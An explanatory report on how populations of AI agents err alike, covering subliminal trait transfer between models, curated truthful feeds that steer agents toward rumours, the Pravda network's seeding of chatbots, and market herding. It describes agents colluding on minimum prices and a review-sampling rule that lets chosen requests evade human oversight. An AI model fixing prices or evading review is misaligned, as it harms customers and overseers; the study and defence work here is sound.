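Experiments with images and captions partly support the theory. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, repeatedly trained one model that draws pictures from captions and another that writes captions for pictures. Adding a second model helped when the researchers had trained it on human-made data and then left it unchanged. When both models kept updating on synthetic data, the second model could make collapse worse.

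Not every loop lost variety. The captions became more varied over the generations, although their grammar and fluency suffered.

The picture model also changed in ways nobody had chosen. Over ten generations, its colours became more saturated, and its pictures of most of the ten occupations tested included more women, although the captions it trained on did not mention gender. When the researchers reduced the saturation after each generation, the gender balance in most occupations moved back towards its starting point. So changing one feature of the data can also change a seemingly unrelated trait.

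### One teacher and many students

Developers often use distillation, in which they train a small, cheap model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). If many firms distil their purchasing agents from the same teacher, the teacher's error becomes the shared error *c* in the variance formula, and each student's imperfect imitation adds a private error *u*ᵢ.

Suppose the teacher's price forecasts are typically off by $6, and each student adds an independent error of $3. The error correlation between two students is then 36/(36 + 9), or 0.8, and a thousand students count as only 1.25 independent agents. If the firms improve the distillation so that each student adds only $1, every student becomes more accurate, but the correlation rises to 0.97 because students that copy the teacher more closely also resemble each other more closely.

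The students become even more alike if they train on the same set of examples, because they also learn its accidental quirks. If each firm uses the teacher to generate a separate set, those quirks vary between students, but the students still share the teacher's systematic errors. Correcting the teacher does not correct students that have already trained on its output.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

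A firm might try to avoid a teacher's biases by using it only for harmless material. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that this can fail, and named the effect subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers.
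3. They train a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same base model but never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

The lists look meaningless, but the teacher's instruction slightly changes how often it writes each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the teacher's preference these frequencies pass on to students. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, with no other pattern. Students from Pythia, a family of small models, still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect. Students from another family, OLMo, showed only 5% to 36%, so the order or context of the numbers must matter more for them.

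*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that a student that learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers mostly learns one general shift in its internal activity, which approximates the effect of the teacher's instruction. If the teacher and student started as the same model, that shift changes both the numbers and the favourite animal in the same way. In a different model, the change that produces the same numbers may be unrelated to any preference for owls.

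This would explain why Cloud and colleagues found the effect with number lists only when the teacher and student had the same base model. Tang and colleagues tested this requirement by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They counted transfer as clear when a student was more likely to name the animal than every comparison student, all trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs, percentage points |
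|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but without one the effect is usually very small and only occasionally large. The biggest rise with different starting parameters and a different data order was 61 points. The models had a few hundred million parameters or slightly more, and the researchers tried many training settings to see whether transfer could happen at all.

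The finding matters for populations of agents because many agents share a base model. If a thousand firms adapt the same base model with data from one teacher, a slant in the teacher could push all their agents in the same direction through examples that no reviewer would question. The experiments test whether a student picks up its teacher's preference. They don't measure how similar the students of one teacher become, so the size of this effect in a population is unknown.

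### How fragile is the effect?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning depends on unusual conditions. LoRA saves compute by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original model unchanged. They found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

The transfer of a preference from teacher to student also depended on the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training. The figure was 20% with instructions that called it ChatGPT and 13% with no instructions, not much above the 9% before training. Meta's Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

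Feng and colleagues traced the result about adapter size to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes a model. When they chose the best rate for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a model with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a model with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time.

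They then showed that adapters are only one way to produce the effect. Large adapters trained on 10,000 lists hardly picked up the preference, but they picked it up strongly when the researchers added a penalty for changing the model too much. Developers use such penalties to prevent unwanted side effects of training, but here the penalty increased one. More unique examples also strengthened the transfer. Full training needed far more data than small adapters did to transfer the preference, so the lack of transfer in small experiments doesn't show that full training is safe with large datasets. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full training in a small Pythia model.

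These results show how strong the effect can be rather than its usual strength. For each setting, Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that produced the most transfer without making the model incoherent. A developer who isn't trying to pass on a preference would often choose a different rate.

Simple tests can also miss a trait that has transferred. Many students in Feng and colleagues' experiments gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but still included the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour can also raise a student's preference for related colours, which a test for the original colour alone would not detect.

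Ordinary text can also pass on a model's preferences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with a favourite animal paraphrased unrelated sentences, and a student based on the same model was trained on the paraphrases. Of the five animal preferences tested, two passed on strongly, two weakly and one not at all. The two strong ones passed on even when the sentences contradicted them.

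Text can also transfer a preference between different families of models. Feng and colleagues describe experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answered ordinary requests. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned the country or seemed to favour it, yet students from other model families still acquired the preference. Later work found faint traces of it in the text that people and models could often recognise. The process probably differs from the one in the number lists, since any model that understands the text can learn from such traces. Using a different base model from the teacher's should therefore protect an agent much better against hidden patterns in numbers than against a slight slant in prose.

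Work published in 2026 found that harmful training data can pass screening. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering data by its meaning may not control which traits a student model inherits.

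## How false claims spread and how a feed can be used to steer agents

A slant in training data reaches agents only after a developer trains a new model on it. A false claim can enter an agent's context within minutes, and the agent can pass it on the same day. How far the claim spreads depends largely on whether agents get it from one another or all read it in the same place.

### The reproduction number

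The reproduction number of a disease is the average number of people each infected person infects. For a false claim, it is the average number of new agents that each convinced agent convinces:

reproduction number = agents told by each carrier × chance that one exposure convinces an agent

Above 1, the claim keeps spreading until it runs short of new agents. Below 1, it dies out.

Suppose each exposure to the rumour that a supplier is bankrupt convinces 5% of agents, and each convinced agent tells three peers. The reproduction number is then 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. A rumour that starts with one agent will convince fewer than 0.2 others on average, counting every later round. It could keep spreading only if each convinced agent told more than 20 peers.

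If the same rumour appears in a briefing with 1,000 readers, it convinces about 50 of them in one step. Those 50 tell three peers each, which eventually convinces about nine more. The agents are just as sceptical as before, so a low reproduction number among peers does not protect them against a shared source.

The rumour still dies out after that, unless convinced agents can write to something that many others read, such as a forum or a shared memory store. If 2% of convinced agents get the rumour into another text with 1,000 new readers, each of those texts convinces 50 more agents. The reproduction number rises to 0.15 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.15, so the rumour grows.

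The figure of 50 is only an average. If the thousand readers judge the rumour independently, the number convinced will usually be between 36 and 64. If they all run on one model and react identically, a 5% chance means that about one rumour in 20 convinces all of them and the rest convince none. Someone who wants to steer them can try 20 versions of a rumour, and if each has an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one convinces everybody is 64%.

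Experiments in 2024, the best known being Agent Smith, studied malicious inputs that spread from agent to agent like an infection. Claims spread in a more complicated way, because whether an agent accepts or repeats one can depend on how many others already have.

### Predicting spread from one agent's answers

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* measures how an agent's decision to share a post depends on support from the accounts it follows. The researchers told a small Mistral model to act as a social media user who wants engagement. They showed it one of four political posts, said how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share it. They asked 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of supporters.

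In a network, an agent decides again each time another of its contacts shares the post. If *f*(*m*) is the chance that it shares when *m* contacts have done so, the chance that it has shared by then is

1 − [1 − *f*(1)] × [1 − *f*(2)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*)]

For example, if the chances of sharing a post are 5%, 10% and 20% for the first three contacts, there is about a 32% chance that the agent will have shared it by the third.

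Predicting whether an agent would share a post required knowing both how many of its contacts had shared it and what proportion they made up. When two of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent almost never did. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, which is the same proportion, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about six contacts (30%) had shared it, while agents with 152 contacts needed about 15 (10%). Anyone trying to steer an agent that follows many accounts therefore needs to control more accounts, but a smaller proportion of what the agent sees.

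The researchers then ran networks of 1,000 agents. In a network where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, between 6% and 15% of agents, depending on the post, had to share a post at the start for it to reach half of the population. In a sparse network, where agents had two contacts on average, a post about gun ownership reached 73% of agents after only 1.6% shared it at the start. It spread so widely because agents were quick to share it: in the single-agent tests, an agent with three contacts shared this post 82% of the time after one of them had, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

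Calculations based on one agent's answers came close to the results of the full simulations, including the points at which posts suddenly began to spread widely. The calculations failed when the researchers averaged the answers over agents with different numbers of contacts. In the network with a few highly connected agents, the averaged version wrongly predicted that posts would spread widely from almost any start.

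This success comes partly from the setup, in which the simulated agents had no memory and saw only the post and the count. The study also covers only one small model, and an agent can share a post for engagement without believing it. But a developer could use the method to estimate a tipping point before releasing a population of agents, as long as the test records everything the agents will respond to.

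### Committed minorities

A small group of agents can also shift a population by never changing its answer. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) paired agents at random and had each pick a name from a list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last few rounds, and its prompt didn't indicate that it belonged to a group. Groups of 24 agents still settled on one name.

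The researchers then added agents that always used a different name, and looked for the smallest number that would get everyone else to switch to it. That number ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which name was already in use. The lowest figure came from a group of 48, where 2% is one agent. Experiments with people have suggested a threshold of about 25%, but these results give no reason to expect a single threshold for AI models.

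The thresholds vary partly because groups favoured certain names even when the individual agents had shown no preference before playing. Overturning a favoured name took more committed agents, while groups running Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the less favoured name without any. Testing a single agent would not have revealed these group preferences.

The names in that game were arbitrary. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used opinions on which agents do have preferences, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. At each step, one agent saw a list of what all the others currently supported, without their reasons, and stated which opinion it wanted to support. Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, so that it runs from −1 to 1. Across nine models and 100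 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always fitted one S-shaped curve:

chance = ½{1 + tanh[*J*(*m* + *b*)]}

Here *J* is the strength of the pull towards the majority and *b* is the model's own preference for the first opinion.

Suppose *J* is 2 and *b* is 0.2. An agent facing an evenly split group chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, but only 4% of the time if everyone else supports the second. A group that starts out agreeing on the second opinion can therefore stay there, with about 94% supporting it, even though most would choose the first if the group were evenly split. At this value of *J*, this can happen when *b* is below about 0.27. With a stronger preference, the group moves to the first opinion.

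For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck. The figure was about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents and later removed them. On a question about gender policy, 35 stubborn agents pushed 50 ordinary ones to the opposite view, and the ordinary agents kept that view after the stubborn ones were removed. On energy, the group returned to its original view even after 225 stubborn agents had been added. For some pairs, fewer than 10% stubborn agents were enough to change the group's view. The agents react to the opinions they see, so a few accounts that post a lot can have the same effect as many accounts. A feed that selects which opinions to display could do the same without adding any agents.

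The formulas also imply that some of these shifts are much easier to reverse than to cause. In the example above, it takes about 40 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones to tip a group away from the opinion it prefers, but only about four to tip it back. A few well-informed agents that refuse to follow the crowd could therefore correct a group, provided the group's own preference is for the right answer.

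De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of the opinion it would normally reach. That opposite opinion need not be false or harmful. Their agents also had no information except other agents' opinions. Agents conform less when they can work out the answer to a question. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the six models that were most reliable at solving the test problems gave in to the group 10.4% of the time. People gave in 32% of the time in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which a unanimous group misjudged the lengths of lines. Each of the 12 models tested conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, which suggests that agents are easiest to steer on questions they cannot check for themselves.

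The evidence is mixed on whether better models conform less. De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, but such models herded less in the Music Lab rerun. *LLMs Trust Their Own* found no significant link between how well a model solves the problems and how much it conforms.

A tipping point can also be an artefact of how researchers count. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which five agents do best if at least three cooperate. They secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the game itself. With four agents reversed, groups succeeded only 12% of the time, but they would have succeeded 78% of the time under the agents' original choices. Most of the collapse therefore came directly from the reversals, not from honest agents losing trust. This objection does not apply to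 the lasting shifts that De Marzo and colleagues found, because they counted the ordinary agents separately and the shifts persisted after the stubborn agents were gone.

### Misleading agents with true statements

A feed can steer its readers without containing a single false statement. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, built such feeds from real Twitter posts about six news events. GPT-4.1 mini played three roles:

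1. A writer picks true reports that make a chosen rumour seem plausible, without stating it as fact.
2. An editor splits the result into short posts and arranges their order.
3. A director checks each post against the original reports, scores how strongly the feed seems to support the rumour, and sends weak versions back for revision.

In one feed about the Sydney café siege, posts mentioned a police cordon, hostages visible through the windows and a count of 13 people. The agent reading the feed concluded that there were 13 hostages, although nobody had posted that these 13 people were hostages. In a feed about the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, early posts placed a police officer at the scene and a later one reported his death, and the agent concluded that he was the first victim.

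Each agent first read the feed and reported its conclusions without knowing the rumour, then had to say whether the feed supported the rumour. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours. On average, proprietary models accepted 74% and models with public parameters accepted 70%.

Most of the effect came from careful selection and arrangement. Agents accepted 77% of the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours when the three roles worked together, but only 27% when a single prompt produced the whole feed. Asking two of the smaller models to reason step by step made them accept more rumours, perhaps because they used the extra steps to justify the missing connection.

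This makes the feeds hard to filter, because a filter that checks posts one at a time will find nothing false. Removing the most influential post usually doesn't help either. Hu and colleagues identified the post in each feed that most increased belief in the rumour when an agent saw it alone. Removing that post changed the agent's verdict from true to false in only 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% for a random post. Adding such posts to ordinary feeds did not consistently make the rumour more believable.

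The acceptance rates probably overstate how often agents would be misled in practice. The main test didn't let agents answer that they were uncertain. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, and the agents may already have known about these famous events. Acceptance fell when the researchers used fictional names and rebuilt the feeds. The models were also well behind today's best, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku among the newest.

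### Why five analysts were no better than one

Hu and colleagues tried two ways of catching the errors. In the first, five copies of a model read the same feed, and the system accepted a rumour only if at least three copies did. It still accepted 60% to 75% of rumours. In the second, another model judged each rumour after reading the feed and all five reports, and it accepted 58% to 70%.

The five analysts' agreement was not independent confirmation. They had read only the feed and ran on the same model, so they tended to fill the same gap with the same guess. A sixth analyst would have helped only by consulting another source, such as a police statement that gave the number of hostages.

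The voting figures fit this explanation. If five agents each accept 70% to 74% of rumours and their errors are independent, a majority vote should accept 84% to 89%, because voting magnifies errors when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The actual majority-vote rates were close to those for single agents, as we would expect if a feed usually misleads either most of the five agents or few of them. The judge could see the original posts, but it was a small DeepSeek model, so a stronger judge might have caught more errors.

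### A monitor that looks for missing evidence

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor, in which a language model labels each post by whether it would establish the claim if accurate, only make the claim plausible, count against it or be irrelevant to it. If the posts strongly favour the claim but none would establish it alone, the monitor warns the agent, which may then answer that it is uncertain.

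The alarm went off for 91% of the misleading feeds and for 4% of ordinary feeds that listed posts about the same events in chronological order. Feeds that the same three roles built around true claims are a harder test. Only 39% of these contained a post that established the claim, so the alarm could go off for as many as 61% of them. The monitor checks one post at a time, so it misses claims that several posts establish together. For instance, two altitude readings can together prove that a plane descended rapidly.

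With the monitor, four models made correct decisions 11 to 29 percentage points more often on the original feeds and 6 to 14 points more often on the versions with fictional names. Part of this gain may have come from the option to be uncertain, which the agents did not have without the monitor. An uncertain answer counted as correct for a rumour and wrong for a true claim. Since 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, an agent that never accepted a claim would have been right 66% of the time. The monitored agents scored 68% to 77% with fictional names and lower with real names. A fair test would offer the uncertain option in both conditions and report accuracy on rumours and true claims separately.

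### Finding the source that lies

Agents have a better chance against false claims when their sources can contradict one another. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable. Because of the overlap, the liar's reports would eventually conflict with those of an honest scout.

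As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy on the route task stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models also came closer to the best possible score in the other scenarios.

This skill is little help when a shared source contains an error, because all four scouts would repeat the error without contradicting one another. It also would not expose the feeds of Hu and colleagues, since every post in them is true.

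Making agents more suspicious in general also has a drawback. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, groups failed when they gave too little weight to the one member who held a decisive fact. A listener has to discount a lone liar but believe a lone agent with real evidence. Anthropic argues that adjusting the listener's overall level of trust therefore fixes one failure but worsens the other.

### The Pravda network

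The best-known attempt to steer AI models through the text they take in is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that its 150 sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It has few human readers, and The Decoder cites traffic data of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of its sites. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, therefore suspected that the network was publishing for chatbots, a tactic now called LLM grooming.

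Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported an audit by their company, NewsGuard, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. The same month, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia cited the network's sites, which gives the material a second route to AI models.

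*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a peer-reviewed study, disputes the size of the effect. In April 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question from two cities and in several sessions. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim, 8% cited a Pravda site and 1% cited one in support of a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

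They attribute the remaining citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All but a few of the 34 answers that cited the network came from very specific questions that closely matched its stories. On such questions, a chatbot that searches the web may find only the network's stories.

The study's figures are also uncertain. Its 416 answers come from only 13 questions, and different chatbots tended to get the same ones wrong, so the answers amount to far fewer than 416 independent observations. The two explanations are compatible, since a network that publishes millions of articles can fill data voids on purpose. We can therefore infer little about why someone published the claims from where the chatbots found them. Ridl likewise argues that the study does not contradict NewsGuard's broader finding.

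Later tests cover other Russian sources. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Demos, which examined AI answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tests subjects chosen because they had little mainstream coverage. On these, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.

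| Test | What it asked about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids* | Kremlin claims, some widely debunked and some obscure | 5% |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 70–71% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of this range, though the tests also used different models and definitions of a repeated claim. None of the figures measures how often users receive such answers, which depends on how often they ask about these subjects. If one question in 1,000 fell into a data void and chatbots repeated false claims in 70% of those cases, these would make up 0.07% of all answers.

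Although chatbots hardly ever repeat planted pages on average, one such page could mislead most of the thousand purchasing agents at once. This could happen if they all look up the same small supplier on the same morning, because they would all be asking the same obscure question.

The audits don't show whether the false claims reached the chatbots through the context path or the training path. Some developers already filter their training data to guard against the latter. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network's sites, along with others under EU sanctions, from the model's training data. Excluding the sites does not remove all their claims, because the network copies most of its material from other sources that may still be in the data.

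## When many agents act alike in markets and on shared resources

Accurate information can also do harm if too many agents act on it at once. Suppose the morning briefing correctly reports that one supplier is selling solvent for 5% less than its rivals. The supplier can fill 130 orders a day. An agent that found the offer alone would save its firm money, but if all thousand agents place an order, 870 firms go without that day. In a financial market, a thousand agents might buy the same underpriced stock until it is overpriced, or all try to sell it when nobody wants to buy.

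The damage depends on how often the agents act on the same day, which can't be seen from any one agent's record. Suppose a thousand agents each order from a supplier on 10% of days. If they choose their days independently, the supplier gets about 100 orders a day, and gets more than 130 on only about one day in a thousand. If they all choose the same days, it gets a thousand orders on one day in ten and none on the others.

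### Why agents give a public signal too much weight

Agents that gain by matching one another rely on shared information more than its accuracy justifies. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, proved this for agents that each have two pieces of evidence, a public signal that everyone sees and a private signal of their own. Each agent wants to act in line with the truth, but also to stay close to what the others do. If *h* is the strength of this coordination motive, from 0 to 1, an agent's best action is

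(1 − *h*) × its estimate of the truth + *h* × its estimate of the others' average action

A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision *P* and each private signal has precision *Q*, then once no agent can gain by changing its approach, they all give the public signal a weight of

*P*/[*P* + (1 − *h*)*Q*]

With equally precise signals and no coordination motive, each signal gets half of the weight. A coordination motive of 0.5 raises the public signal's weight to 1/1.5, or two thirds.

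For example, suppose the briefing forecasts a cardboard price of $110, and one agent's own evidence points to $100. Its best estimate of the truth is $105. But the other agents have also read $110, and it guesses that their private evidence averages $105, so it expects their estimates to average $107.50 and raises its forecast to be closer to theirs. The others reason in the same way, and the adjustments end when everyone gives the briefing two thirds of the weight, which puts this agent's forecast at $106.67. A firm might want its forecast to be close to others' if it has to quote prices close to its competitors'.

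The extra weight makes the agents' errors more alike. With equal weights, the briefing's error accounts for half of each agent's squared error, so the error correlation *r* is 0.5. With two thirds of the weight on the briefing, *r* is 0.8, and the effective number of agents in a very large group falls from 2 to 1.25.

### Svensson's reply

Morris and Shin also proved that making a public signal more precise can leave agents further from the truth on average, because they then neglect their private evidence even more. Many readers took this as a reason for central banks to publish less. Svensson (2006), in a comment on their paper also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that the same model usually supports publishing more.

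Greater precision does harm only if the coordination motive is above 0.5 and

*P*/*Q* < (2*h* − 1)(1 − *h*)

The right side is at most 1/8, when *h* is 0.75, so the condition can hold only if the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as one agent's private signal. Svensson considers this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private forecaster. He also showed that a public signal as precise as the private ones is always better than no public signal.

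In the cardboard example, if an agent's squared error is 1 with private evidence alone, adding the briefing reduces it to 0.56. Weighting both signals equally would reduce it to 0.50, so the overweighting loses only about a ninth of the benefit.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted in their response, *Social Value of Public Information*, that Svensson had opened a debate about how large the effect is. Not all later work supports Svensson. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the case against publishing becomes considerably stronger if the central bank also influences the economy directly through its policies.

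An AI briefing that draws on more documents than any one agent could read would probably pass Svensson's test. But the test averages the agents' separate errors, so a thousand mistakes count the same whether they happen on one day or on different days. If someone relies on the agents' average forecast, the briefing makes that forecast worse. Although it nearly halves each agent's squared error, it raises the squared error of a thousand agents' average from 0.001, with private evidence alone, to 0.44.

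Morris and Shin make a similar point about a planner who cares only about the average action. If a thousand agents each have a private signal as precise as the public one, the planner would want the public signal to get a weight of 1/1,001, because it is one of 1,001 equally precise signals. They add that real private signals often draw on some of the same information, in which case fewer of their errors cancel out.

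### When agents do better by differing

The solvent buyers have the opposite motive, since each does better if the others order elsewhere, so in the model they rely less on the public signal. With equally precise signals and a motive of 0.5 to differ, the public signal gets 40% of the weight agents place on their evidence. Agents that think about what others will do can therefore avoid some of the crowding without a coordinator.

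AI agents in experiments often make the same choices as one another. In a test for its August 2026 study, Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game. Eighteen of them named their separate copies of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half chose either a program that renders realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

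Matching names are harmless, but the same tendency to act alike can exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

That run doesn't show how much of the damage came from the agents' similarity. When capacity is short, each agent gains by asking more often, whatever model it uses, so a varied group might also have flooded the system. A run with mixed models would help separate the two explanations. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models, but it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

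Acting alike can also benefit the agents at other people's expense. In a pricing game, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same amount. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. The sellers wrote this shared source themselves, and its accuracy helped them keep prices up.

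### Choosing at random from a shared input

Agents that cannot coordinate can still share limited capacity if each decides at random whether to use it. Ezaki and colleagues found that a shared identifier can prevent this from working, as in the near-unanimous groups described earlier.

The cause was the identifier, not just the identical prompts. When the researchers removed the identifier, all four copies of GPT-6 Sol agreed 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance. The dependence on the identifier also came from reasoning. In tests of single agents, the identifier affected the choices of every model that reasoned before answering, while the three models tested without reasoning followed neither of the numerical rules the researchers had found.

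Ezaki and colleagues hadn't asked for random choices in the original prompt, so they added an instruction to participate at random with a probability of one third, independently of the other agents. Groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61% of the time with GPT-6 Sol (18% expected by chance) and 69% of the time with Gemini 3.8 Flash (40% expected by chance).

In another test, the agents had to pick about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. GPT-6 Sol picked 17 of 1,008 new requests, which looks close to the target, but all 17 were among the 18 requests whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Anyone who knew this rule and could choose an identifier could avoid review. If many firms used the same model for such checks, requests with the same identifiers would escape review at all of them.

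The problem largely disappeared when each request came with a random number. All four models tested followed that number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Only six of the numbers called for a review, so this is a small test of whether agents reliably take rare actions.

These rules are also sensitive to wording. Calling the field a record's identifier instead of an agent's weakened the effect, and 21 of the 89 predictions the researchers fixed in advance failed. A group that behaves independently with one prompt may not do so with another.

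### A simulated market

In markets, similar actions also change the price that every agent sees next. Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single asset. The asset's true value starts at $100, rises to $120 in round 33 and falls to $90 in round 66. Each AI trader sees recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold. The price rises when buy orders exceed sell orders and falls when the reverse is true.

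When the estimate was good, the AI traders brought the price closer to the true value, and the models that traded more per dollar of mispricing left smaller price errors. The researchers then added eight comments to every trader's prompt in each round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the other, all eight said the estimate was 25% to 30% too high.

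| AI traders | Remaining price error, no comments | Orders in the right direction, mixed comments | Orders in the right direction, false comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 (Flash Lite without comments, Flash with them) | $1.33 | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.69 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $2.10 | 100% | 42% |

When the true value jumped to $120, a trader that believed the false comments would have estimated it at $92 to $96, and so would have sold at $100 when it should have bought. The price became less accurate as the number of AI traders increased. In a market with only AI traders, the average price error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

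Traders shared their comments in both versions, so the harm came from the comments all pointing in the same wrong direction, not from sharing alone. The test may exaggerate how easily this happens, because the false comments also told the traders to use the lower figure. Some of the effect could come from following instructions rather than believing a claim. Each combination of model, comments and proportion of AI traders also had only three runs.

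The researchers did not test whether adding more traders would help. They argue that it would not, based on the variance formula and a separate test of seven models. In that test, the part of a single model's trades unrelated to mispricing had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. A very large group would therefore reduce this variance only about as much as two independent traders would.

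Capability is more clearly linked to higher correlation than to higher risk. The error that remains in a large group is the correlation multiplied by the variance of one agent's error, and better models may have a smaller variance. If an improvement raised the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 but halved the variance, the remaining error would fall from 30% to 25% of the original variance. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both quantities, but they show only that correlation rises. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models in the simulated market, chose the wrong direction most often when exposed to false comments, but those comments increased volatility less with Sonnet than with the other two. These results show that better models can make a market riskier, but not that they usually do.

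### Runs and crashes before AI agents

A single false report moved markets long before traders used language models. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within minutes. Trading programs that scanned news feeds for alarming words probably sped up the fall, but people also sold after reading the tweet, and prices alone don't show how much each group contributed. The index recovered almost as quickly as it fell because the agency and the White House were able to deny the story within minutes.

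Automated traders can also trade in the same direction at once even when no false report prompts them. Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 shows how shared information can affect people who need to anticipate one another. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) cites research and news reports that link the run to depositors reading the same information on Twitter. A depositor who is unsure about a bank has a reason to withdraw money if others are likely to.

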